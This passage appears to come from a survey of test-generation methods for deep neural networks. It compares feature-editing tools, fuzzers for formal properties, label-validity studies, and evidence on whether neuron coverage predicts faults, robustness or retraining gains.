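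*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) holds a requirement fixed and varies everything that should be irrelevant to it, to test whether those irrelevant features affect the model's behaviour. For example, the rule about the vehicle ahead doesn't mention its colour, so the colour shouldn't affect whether the car accelerates.

An expert first writes a tree of features. "Vehicle in front" might branch into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue. The tree can also contain blank slots for features that nobody has listed. The tool, SeFaR, then repeats three steps:

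1. Take 100 images on which the model obeys the rule. An image-editing model changes one feature in each of them, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and makes ten versions.
2. Run the model on the 1,000 edited images and collect the failures.
3. Ask a model that understands both images and text what changed between each original and its failing version. Group similar descriptions, and use the most common ones as the features for the next round.

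Changing the vehicle to green made the driving model fail in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue and 10.5% for trucks. SeFaR also revealed failures with teal vehicles, though teal wasn't in the expert's tree. This partly answers the objection from supporters of coverage that testers can aim only at failures they have already imagined, since a person had to think of colour but didn't have to think of teal.

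Features can also interact. Under one rule, a car in the leftmost lane, away from intersections, must not steer left. Changing the lighting led to violations in 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%. Combining features doesn't always raise the failure rate, though. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, a lower rate than for green vehicles in general.

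After SeFaR's edits, 93.4% of images still met the requirement's precondition. On average, 16.3% of tests failed, but that figure excludes the combinations of rule and feature that produced no failures in the first round. For example, changing the whole background had no effect under four of the seven driving rules, but it caused failures in about 90% of tests under the leftmost-lane rule. The driving model was trained on simulator images, so failures on new scenery aren't surprising.

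The expert has to be careful about what counts as irrelevant. If a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, the rule no longer applies when the bus is changed into an ordinary car, so passing the car is not a failure.

### Falsifying a formal property

A tester can write the condition in numbers instead of using language or a generator. A formal property sets a lowest and highest permitted value for every input, and a condition that the outputs must meet. For example, it might require the logit for "stop" to stay above all the others when each pixel of a stop-sign photograph is within 0.01 of its original value.

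Falsification means searching for a counterexample, an input within the permitted ranges for which the output condition is false. A single counterexample disproves the property, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. Verification tools try to prove that no counterexample exists. Zhang and Sui (2026) note in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* that these tools have trouble with deeper networks.

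The output condition can be narrower than "any wrong answer". For instance, a tester concerned only about cars speeding through junctions could require "stop" to score higher than every speed-limit sign and ignore confusion with other signs.

Zhang and Sui's fuzzer, published in June 2026, combines this kind of target with neuron coverage:

1. Choose seeds from a pool, favouring those with more energy.
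2. Mutate them. Half the time, the fuzzer follows the gradient with FGSM or PGD. Otherwise, it adds random noise or pushes the values up or down by a fixed step.
3. Move any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
4. Run the network, check the output condition and record which neurons were active.
5. Add the mutant to the pool if it violates the property or activates a new neuron.

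energy = 100 if the property fails + 10 if the input adds coverage

If the pool contains one seed that violates the property and ten that only added coverage, the fuzzer picks the violating seed half the time. It keeps exploring, but often returns to places where it has already found a failure.

The fuzzer also adjusts its step size to each input's permitted range. If one input may vary by 100 units and another by 1, it can change the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. The same step for both would be too small for the first or too large for the second.

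Its main advantage is speed. Older fuzzers for networks usually handle one input at a time, while this one works on up to 199 properties in a single run of the network. Zhang and Sui compared it with a one-at-a-time version on traffic signs and two sets of small photographs. The one-at-a-time version had 60 seconds per property, while the new one had 60 seconds for all of a network's properties together.

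| Benchmark | Inputs per second: one at a time | In batches | Counterexamples: one at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 80 | 418 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 524 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 11 | 431 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

On TinyImageNet, the new fuzzer found half as many counterexamples again in one minute as the older method found in more than three hours.

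However, the number of counterexamples is a poor measure of success here, because one is enough to disprove a property. The traffic-sign benchmark had about 44 properties, and the new fuzzer found around 1,700 counterexamples for each on average. The number of properties disproved would be more informative.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the reward for coverage helps, because both versions used it. On traffic signs, both activated every neuron. Zhang and Sui attribute the extra counterexamples mainly to speed. All their properties required the model's answer to stay the same within the permitted ranges, so they tested the method only on ordinary misclassification, though it also accepts narrower conditions.

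### What each technique asks of the tester

| Technique | What the tester can specify | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAtash | Ranges of measurable features, such as slant and brightness | A program that measures the features and a safe way to edit inputs |
| Mimicry | The class on one side of a boundary | A StyleGAN trained on similar images |
| RBT4DNN | A rule about what a scene contains and what the model must do | A glossary, labelled training images and a generator for each precondition |
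| SeFaR | The same kind of rule, plus features that shouldn't matter | An expert's feature tree, images that meet the rule, an image editor and a model that describes changes |
| Zhang and Sui's fuzzer | A range for every input value and a condition on the outputs | Numerical limits and access to the network's gradients |

A computer can check a formal property exactly, so any counterexample the fuzzer reports is within the property's input limits and produces an output that breaks its condition. DeepAtash can also check slant and brightness exactly, because they are simple to measure. But nobody knows how to write "a vehicle in the same lane" as a range for each pixel or as a simple measurement.

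Rules about lanes and vehicles come closest to what developers care about, but testing them requires the most supporting models. RBT4DNN needs one model to generate the scene and often another to label that model's training images. SeFaR adds a third kind that explains what changed. An error in any of these models can look like an error in the model under test, as happened with the green-light rule, so people have to inspect a sample of the failures.

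Much of the preparation is reusable. A generator for "a vehicle within 10 metres" depends on the rule and the camera, not on the driving model, so developers can use it again each time they retrain the model. An hour of fine-tuning for every rule may not be worthwhile for a single test of one model, but a company that has to show that each new version obeys the same traffic laws can reuse that work in many tests.

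## Whether misclassification is a specific enough target

The three views disagree most about whether "any input the model gets wrong" is a good enough target. In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed the margin and loss scores for directed testing and described its goal as "specific and well-defined". These are separate properties. A target is well defined if a tester can check whether an input has hit it, and specific if hitting it points to one problem.

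| Target | Can a tester check it? | Does a hit point to one problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash in the lines that a patch changed | Yes | Usually |
| A crash anywhere in the program | Yes | No |
| A wrong answer on a labelled image | Yes | No |
| The model recognises boats by the water around them | Not from one answer | Yes |

A tester can check for a misclassification by comparing the model's answer with the label. But a model could misread a handwritten 3 because the training data had wrong labels or too few thin digits, because a training setting was badly chosen, or because the 3 is a scrawl that no model could read. The tester therefore learns very little about what to fix from the misclassification alone.

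Some errors in neural networks can be detected without labels and point to a particular calculation that needs repair. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) searched for inputs that make a network produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. They trained a digit classifier with a loss function that was deliberately written badly. The classifier reached 98% accuracy and none of the standard digits triggered the error, but their fuzzer quickly found inputs that did.

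A target can guide a search without being specific, since a tester can use the margin to find wrong answers whatever their cause. The lack of specificity matters later, when someone has to decide what to repair or whether 1,000 wrong answers come from one problem or fifty.

### No line of code to aim at

Wang and colleagues base their argument on directed fuzzers, using data races as an example. A data race is a bug in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time. A fuzzer looking for one can favour runs that come close to concurrent code, because a data race can only happen there.

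An ordinary feed-forward network has no place in its code specific to misclassification, because different images run through much the same code. Odena and Goodfellow explain that most branches in the underlying software depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. AFLGo would therefore calculate the same distance for all images and could not use it to rank seeds. A directed search has to measure closeness to the target by output score instead.

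The margin is in one respect a better guide than code distance, which ignores how hard each step is. But the margin measures how close an input is to misclassification, which is only a symptom. Two images with a margin of −0.1 may be close to failing for unrelated reasons, whereas two inputs that approach the same line of OpenSSL are at least approaching the same code.

The best reply is to treat neurons as locations. *DeepFault* (2019) adapts formulas that programmers use to find suspicious lines of code. One of them, Tarantula, compares how often a neuron is active during wrong and right answers:

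suspiciousness = share of wrong answers with the neuron active / (share of wrong answers with it active + share of right answers with it active)

A neuron that is active in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a suspiciousness score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. DeepFault then creates inputs to activate the most suspicious neurons more strongly.

This gives the search an internal target, but the tester needs a set of wrong answers before computing the score. The score also measures association, not cause. If the training data contained few slanted digits, a neuron that responds to slanted strokes might be active in most of the errors even though it works correctly. The remedy would be to add more slanted digits to the training data rather than repair the neuron.

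### Finding the right label for a new image

Misclassification is well defined only when someone knows the right label, and nobody has labelled a newly generated image. Mozumder and colleagues would have preferred to check their generated images against precise specifications, but their method is designed for cases that lack them. Instead, team members independently judged random samples and combined their assessments.

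Most tools avoid this work by keeping the seed's label, which relies on a metamorphic relation. Some of these relations always hold. *HOMRS* (2021) gives the example sin(x + π) = −sin(x), which lets a tester check a sine program without knowing the right answer for each angle.

Relations between images hold only within limits that depend on the image. Besides the 6 that turns into a 9, *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) mentions a 1 that becomes the Chinese character for one after a 90-degree turn. An 8, however, is still an 8 after a half turn.

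A relation that holds for each change can also fail when changes are repeated. A 6 turned by 20 degrees is still a 6, but after five such turns it has rotated 100 degrees and may no longer be recognizable as a 6. Wang and colleagues apply up to five rounds of changes and assume that the label stays the same.

A directed search makes this problem worse. As an image of a 6 becomes more like a 9, a good classifier's logit for "9" rises, and so does the margin. The search therefore moves towards images whose true label is changing, and it reports a failure when the classifier correctly labels the image a 9.

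Keeping changes small usually solves this problem when the changes are faint noise. However, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found small changes that altered the class people assigned to an image but not the model's answer. Some of the models came with a mathematical proof that their answers would not change within that range. The model is wrong in these cases because its answer stays the same, so a search for changed answers can't find the error and a metamorphic test passes it. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models more prone to this kind of error.

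### How many reported failures are real

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often these problems occur. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Ordinary programs often check validity themselves. A square-root function can reject a negative number, for example, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will still name an animal.

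They ran five test generators on classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. DeepXplore, Sinvad and DeepJanus appeared in earlier sections, though here they adapted DeepXplore to test one model at a time. DLFuzz adds noise to an image, while Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of an image generator. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for ImageNet. The starting class was 5 for both digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet.

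Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online. Two people judged each image, choosing a class or marking the image as outside the task. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that people considered valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
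| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Validity and label preservation are different problems. Nine in ten of Sinvad's house-number images looked like house numbers, but fewer than one in ten of those still showed a 5. Only about 8% of Sinvad's reported failures were therefore 5s that the model had misread, compared with 48% for DLFuzz. With Sinvad, a tester who counted misclassifications against the seed's label would have greatly overstated the model's errors.

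The study covers one starting class per task, so the exact percentages could differ for other classes. The sample of 20 photographs per tool is also small. The large gaps between tools on house numbers are harder to dismiss.

False failures should also make up a larger share of reported failures as models improve. Suppose a tool alters 1,000 images of a 5, and 40 of them turn into 6s. A poor model misreads 20% of the remaining 960 and correctly answers 6 for the other 40. The tool reports 232 failures, of which 17% are false. A better model misreads only 1% of the 960, or about 10 images, so the tool reports 50 failures, of which 80% are false. Riccio and Tonella cite a related result from their earlier work, in which failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid for a high-quality model than for a low-quality one.

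Supporters of directed testing can reply that testers should filter the images. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic filters, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs poorly, since these probably differ from that data.

The filters agreed with people 78% of the time, but some of their mistakes were systematic. They rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, mostly because the backgrounds were no longer pure black, although people could read most of the digits. They accepted every ImageNet picture, including Sinvad images that people couldn't recognise as any real object. They also don't check the label, so both filters accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, including the many that no longer showed a 5.

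Better filters and generators can reduce the problem. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses human labels to train a filter and tests it on industrial images as well as CIFAR-10. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), keeping the generator's output closer to typical digits raised the share of test cases that people confirmed from 44% to 80%. Two people assessed the cases, and the 44% figure comes from only 25 cases.

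*DILLEMA* (2025), which edits photographs with a language model and a diffusion model, did better still. People found that only 1 of 300 edited images no longer matched its original label. In driving scenes, they judged that the pedestrians were preserved in 84.6% of cases, but that is only 11 of 13 answers. The missing label is therefore a manageable problem for classifiers, provided that testers have people check a sample.

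### Images that people can't agree on

Some images of digits have no single right label. If half of a group reads an image as a 4 and the other half as a 9, neither answer is clearly wrong. Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the house-number images, and the percentages in the table leave those images out. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* measures ambiguity directly, as the share of images for which people answer "Unsure" when asked whether the image still shows the original class.

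Directed searches are likely to produce ambiguous images. A search that stops at the first wrong answer stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a good classifier should put a digit that looks like both. Testers can require that, say, nine out of ten people agree on the label before they count a failure. That makes the target well defined again, but confirming each failure takes ten judgements instead of one.

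Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, suggest measuring how much change people tolerate and holding the model to the same range. They define visual change with VIF, an existing measure of how much visual information an altered image retains:

visual change = 1 − VIF

The value is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable. The method has four steps:

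1. Choose an alteration, such as artificial frost, and apply it to photographs at many strengths.
2. Show each photograph to people for a fifth of a second and ask them whether it contains a car.
3. Group the photographs by visual change and find the point at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
4. Require the model's accuracy not to fall anywhere below that point.

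The limit for frost on ImageNet photographs was 0.84. A second requirement needs no labels, because it compares the model's answers before and after the alteration. Its limit for frost was 0.91. About 2,000 people judged eight kinds of alteration.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell short by 0.1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the alteration. Some models also ranked very differently than they did on a standard benchmark of damaged images. For JPEG compression, one model ranked first of seven on that benchmark but fifth when tests covered the whole range of compression that people tolerate.

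These limits are much better than an arbitrary cap on pixel changes because they are based on what people can see. But not every misclassification within the range is a failure, because the requirement concerns average accuracy over randomly altered images. A directed search looks for the worst image in the range, which may be one of the few that people misread too.

The limits also depend on the experiment. With more participants, a smaller drop in human accuracy would count as significant, so the tolerated range would shrink. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, so testers can't reuse a limit from one kind of image on another. The measure suits noise, blur, brightness and similar changes but not rotations, so it can't determine how far a tester may rotate a 6.

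### Errors that do different amounts of harm

A test that looks for any misclassification treats all errors alike, although some are more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign will probably slow down, but one that mistakes it for an 80 km/h limit may drive straight through the junction.

A directed search can take this into account. The tester gives each confusion a cost and looks for inputs with a high expected harm:

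expected harm = sum over wrong classes of (probability of the class × cost of that confusion)

Suppose the harm of mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign is 1 and the harm of mistaking it for a speed-limit sign is 20. For one image of a stop sign, the model assigns 51% to "stop" and 49% to "give way", so the expected harm is 0.49. For another, it assigns 60% to "stop", 30% to "give way" and 10% to "speed limit", so the expected harm is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. Both a margin search and a search for harm can use gradients, but the margin search would continue from the first image because it is closer to being misclassified, while the search for harm would continue from the second.

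However, someone has to decide how serious each confusion is, and a classifier for 43 traffic signs has 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. Grouping the signs makes this manageable, but the tester is then aiming at a narrower condition than "any misclassification", as the third view recommends.

Hu and colleagues consider harm earlier, when choosing how to alter images. They start from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which a computer-vision system can go wrong, and keep the 954 that could apply to a single image. An alteration qualifies if it matches one of these hazards. Defocus blur qualifies, for example, because a camera can lose focus. Of the 50 alterations in the two software collections they used, 45 qualified. The checklist can rule out irrelevant alterations, but it doesn't rank the wrong answers that the rest produce.

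### Many failures from one fault

A developer once asked on Stack Overflow why a digit classifier was only 10% accurate. The accepted answer identified a likely typo in the code, which rescaled the training labels instead of the test images. Correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. On the standard 10,000 test digits, that is a drop from 9,000 misclassifications to 500, so this one mistake accounted for about 8,500 of them.

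*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) defines a fault as a human error in developing or training a model that leaves it inadequate for its task. By this definition, many failures are not caused by faults. In the paper's example, a classifier that is 99% accurate misreads 100 of 10,000 digits, possibly without anyone having made a mistake.

Networks also have many kinds of faults. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes the notion of a fault as more complex than in traditional software and classifies faults into 92 types. Jahangirova and colleagues found an average of 1.8 faults per bug in 305 reported bugs, and one bug had 13. The most common faults were a wrong activation function (the simple function a neuron applies to its sum), wrong data preprocessing and a missing layer.

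The number of failures is a poor guide to the number of problems. Yet Guo and colleagues report that the number of error-revealing inputs is the most common measure in studies of coverage-guided test generation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) calls such counts misleading and groups similar failures instead.

Supporters of directed testing reply, with good reason, that crashes aren't specific either. In the large fuzzing experiment by Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, about 340,000 bug reports corresponded to 235 bugs, and nobody concludes from this that fuzzers should stop looking for crashes. A tester can find failures first and sort them afterwards.

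Sorting failures by cause is much easier for ordinary programs, though. A crash report lists the functions that were running, so engineers can group reports by location. After they fix a bug, they can rerun the saved inputs and see which crashes no longer occur. A misclassified image comes with no such list. Developers usually repair a network by retraining it, which can change its answers on images unrelated to the fault. If the new model classifies an image correctly, the fault may have caused the original error, or retraining may have shifted the decision boundary slightly.

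Misclassification is therefore specific enough to guide a search but not to diagnose a model. Wang and colleagues' scores remain useful for finding wrong answers, but a method that finds more of them does not necessarily test the model better.

### When the output isn't a class

The target is weaker still for models that output a number. A driving model might output a steering angle of 4.2 degrees where a human driver chose 5. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that people generally don't know the best angle for a new scene, and that even if they did, it would be hard to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

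Testers can set a threshold for steering error, but small errors don't reliably indicate safe driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two models with similar average errors on recorded data. In simulation, one drove successfully and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) measures how often two kinds of test disagree for three driving models. In each scenario, one test measured the model's steering error on images, and the other had the model drive a simulated car. The tests disagreed in 45.5% to 63.3% of scenarios. With a model called Chauffeur, the car strayed too far from the centre of its lane in 72 of 90 scenarios, but the average steering error looked acceptable in 57 of those 72. The car never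 stayed close enough to the centre when the average steering error looked unacceptable. In one scenario where the tests disagreed, every steering error was under one degree, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* defines misbehaviour at the level of the whole system, so the network misbehaves if its outputs cause the car to break one of its requirements, such as staying in its lane. This target is well defined because a simulator can check it, and a search can aim at it by favouring runs in which the car comes closer to the edge of its lane. But it is even less specific than misclassification, because the car may leave its lane after fifty slightly wrong steering angles, and no single one of them can be identified as the failure.

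The same definition lets testers add requirements for comfort, such as avoiding sudden braking, but each requirement needs its own limit. Models that generate text or images pose a harder problem, since people may disagree about whether an output is good.

### What would settle the point

A fair experiment would count faults instead of failures. Researchers could train a set of digit classifiers with a few known faults each, for example by removing slanted 3s from the training data or mislabelling some of the 7s. They would run three searches with the same amount of computation: one guided by the margin, one by coverage and one by narrower conditions such as a range of slants. People would check the labels of the resulting failures.

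The researchers would then have to match each confirmed failure to a fault. One way is to train a second classifier without that fault and see if it gets the image right. Training involves chance, so they would need to train each classifier several times and count a failure only if the faulty versions usually got the image wrong and the repaired ones usually got it right. Misclassification would be specific enough in practice if the margin search exposed as many of the planted faults as the other searches did, but not if it returned thousands of misread 7s and missed the slanted 3s.

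*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) uses a benchmark that combines nine real faults with artificial ones and lists the known faults in each model. But real faults are hard to collect. Jahangirova and colleagues checked 305 supposedly real bugs from five benchmarks and found that only 47 used realistic data and faithfully matched the original code, fix and training data. They tried to reproduce 90 bugs, applying looser rules to some, and succeeded with 49.

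Artificial faults are easier to produce, but they may not resemble real ones. DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults before training, could fully reproduce only 20% of 305 real bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) also examines this question. The real faults it takes from one benchmark mostly concern training settings and network structure. Such faults often lower accuracy on all kinds of inputs, so an ordinary test set would reveal them. The dispute is about faults that affect a narrow group of inputs, and researchers would probably have to plant those themselves.

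Riccio and Tonella mention one earlier result close to this experiment. A generator searched for inputs on which a sound model and copies with planted faults behave differently. Its tests exposed more real types of fault than tests guided by neuron coverage or by the model's confidence in its answers. Confidence is closely related to the margin, so this result favours a target narrower than "any wrong answer", at least when the aim is to find faults.

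## Whether coverage goes with failures

Coverage-driven testing assumes that, of two test suites with the same number of images, the one with higher coverage should reveal more of the model's faults. The main attempts to check this date from 2019 to 2022 and used image models that are small by today's standards. Their results mostly contradicted the assumption for neuron coverage. One group also measured the variety of the images, without looking inside the model, and found that this was a better guide to the faults a suite would reveal.

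### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, increased coverage and examined how the failures changed. To two existing attacks, PGD and one by Carlini and Wagner, they added a penalty, weighted by λ, for layers in which a few neurons produce most of the activity. With a high λ, the search spreads activity more evenly and activates neurons that would otherwise have stayed inactive.

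They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for four digit classifiers, two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and two driving models. For each model, each attack and each of four activation thresholds, they calculated the correlation between a suite's neuron coverage and the share of its images that the model got wrong. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strong and positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations came from the same digit classifier under the same attack, and a very similar classifier gave weak negative correlations in the same conditions.

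The method itself partly produces this result, because the search has to find wrong answers and spread activity at the same time, and more weight on one goal leaves less for the other. The average attack succeeded on 65% of images with λ at zero, 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000. DeepXplore reported a smaller loss of the same kind when coverage was rewarded. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimizing for neuron coverage reduces the number of failures found, but weaker evidence about suites that have high coverage for other reasons. The correlations also varied between models. For ResNet-56, one of the photograph classifiers, five of the eight were moderately positive, between 0.52 and 0.59.

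High coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two automatic scores designed for judging image generators, leaving out the digits because the scores don't suit them. Only one of 64 correlations strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images. In one pair of suites, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while one score's measure of distance from real images rose from 0.10 to 2.96. When they ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool for driving models, many road scenes came out completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels, so the labels no longer fitted the images.

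In a third test, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 digits, 30 of each, that the model read correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The model then read 45% of them as 8s. An 8 activates more neurons than most digits, so making other digits slightly more like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

They conclude more broadly that raising coverage skews a model's answers towards a few classes. The digit experiment supports this better than their correlations do. Only three of the 64 correlations were strong and positive. Positive correlations outnumbered negative ones by about two to one, but most of them were weak.

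They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a test generator, and their results support the warning. They don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

### Coverage and robustness

Developers usually fix a network by retraining it on the failures that testing found, so coverage might instead be useful in retraining. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for this benefit in 100 models: 25 classifiers of digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and three retrained versions of each. They attacked each original classifier with three methods, then retrained it separately with the successful adversarial examples from each method.

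They measured eight kinds of coverage and estimated robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an image must be before the model's answer can change, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the model's outputs can change as the input changes, so lower is better.

To compare coverage with robustness, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of models and asks whether the one with higher coverage is also the more robust:

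correlation = share of pairs that agree − share of pairs that disagree

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness score, with coefficients between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, −0.29 means that the two measures order about 35% of pairs the same way and 65% the opposite way. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between any coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for a criterion that counts neurons whose activations exceed their training range.

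Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every model, so only the model varied. Their result means that models whose neurons respond more widely to ordinary images are no more robust than others. It doesn't test the premise of coverage-driven testing, which is that a suite with higher coverage reveals more faults in a given model.

In their second comparison, which is more relevant here, they measured how much the adversarial examples raised each model's coverage and how much retraining improved its robustness. The two changes were unrelated for every criterion, except for one negative correlation on CIFAR-10. However, the added images came from ordinary attacks and were not chosen for coverage. The results also differed between families of networks, with GoogLeNet models often showing the opposite pattern to the rest.

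Dong and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The criteria may be so easy to satisfy that they don't distinguish robust models from fragile ones. Retraining also differs from fixing a bug, because it can produce practically a new model, which isn't guaranteed to keep the old one's strengths.

### Retraining a person detector

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) isolate the effect of coverage more cleanly. They trained a model, YOLOv3, on 10,000 photographs of crowds to draw boxes around the people, and set aside 5,000 more photographs to make tests from.

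They altered these photographs with either natural changes, such as adjusting contrast, flipping and cropping, or an adversarial attack. They counted an altered photograph as a bug if the detector's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, fell to at most 60% of its value on the original. A stricter version set the limit at 30%. They then retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training data.

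For some models, a photograph counted as a bug only if it also raised coverage. The table shows how much the detectors improved on the original detector, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Bugs used for retraining | Tested on | Without the coverage condition | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Ordinary photographs | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial photographs | 63.5% | 60.3% |
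| Natural changes | Corrupted photographs | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial changes | Ordinary photographs | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial photographs | 67.2% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted photographs | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but requiring higher coverage added nothing. The table is not evidence that coverage does harm, because each figure in the "without" column averages only two models. In the second row, those two models gained 58.3% and 68.6%, and that ten-point gap is much larger than any difference between the columns.

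The coverage condition was also at a disadvantage. It can only exclude photographs, so those detectors probably had fewer bugs to learn from. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also checked whether each altered photograph activated more neurons than its original, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer checks whether an input activates neurons that no earlier input did. A photograph can activate more neurons than its original without adding to the suite's total coverage, or activate a neuron for the first time without activating more neurons than its original.

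### From failures to clusters

All three studies judge testing by wrong answers or by robustness, and neither tells a developer how many separate problems a suite has exposed.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to count those problems. They worked with unaltered images from standard datasets, which avoids doubtful labels, and estimated the faults in each model as follows:

1. Run the model on its training and test images and collect every image it gets wrong.
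2. Describe each of these images by 512 numbers taken from a late layer of VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet photographs. These numbers reflect shapes, colours and other content.
3. Add two more numbers, for the correct class and for the class the model gave.
4. Compress the 514 numbers into a shorter list with UMAP, a method that keeps similar items close together.
5. Group the images with HDBSCAN, which treats crowded regions as clusters and sets aside images that belong to none.
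6. Count each cluster as one fault.

The method sorts a classifier's errors into clusters and treats each cluster as one fault. A test suite detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster. One digit classifier misread 1,215 of the 10,000 test digits, and these errors formed 85 clusters. A classifier of house numbers made 3,009 errors on its test set, which formed 147 clusters.

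The count depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 settings for each model. To choose among them, they used two standard scores that reward tight, well-separated clusters and inspected the features of the clustered images.

They then checked whether a cluster behaves like a fault. If its images fail for one reason, training on some of them should correct the model's errors on the others. For each of the ten largest clusters from each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, they retrained the classifier on its original data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. The original model got all these images wrong, so accuracy started at 0%.

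| Model | Rest of the same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The difference is large, so the clusters capture something real, but each one may not be a fault. Training on images usually helps a model with similar images, whether or not the original errors had a common cause. More than a quarter of the errors in other clusters also disappeared, although the model had received no extra examples from them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. Retraining could also have corrected errors on many borderline images by chance. Retraining the model with no added images would show how often that happens.

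By the definitions used for ordinary software, a cluster is a group of similar failures that may or may not come from one fault. Counting clusters is still better than counting individual failures, because it prevents a test suite from scoring highly by finding the same error repeatedly.

### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had a way to count faults, so they could compare coverage with geometric diversity, a measure that does not depend on the model under test. Geometric diversity treats each image as a vector of its features and measures the volume that the vectors span.

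Suppose a digit has only two features, slant and thickness, each from 0 to 1. Image A is slanted and thin, with features (1, 0). Image B is upright and thick, with features (0, 1). Image C is almost the same as A, with features (0.9, 0.2). For two images with features (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the arrows form two sides of a parallelogram, and the score is its area squared:

geometric diversity = (a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁)²

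| Suite | Calculation | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1 × 1 − 0 × 0)² | 1 |
| A and C | (1 × 0.2 − 0 × 0.9)² | 0.04 |
| A and a copy of A | (1 × 0 − 0 × 1)² | 0 |

The pair that differs most gets the highest score. For larger suites, the features form a matrix V with one row for each image, and the score is the determinant of VVᵀ. This is the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the rows of V. In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues proposed a similar determinant to repair NLC, but theirs is computed from the activity of the model under test.

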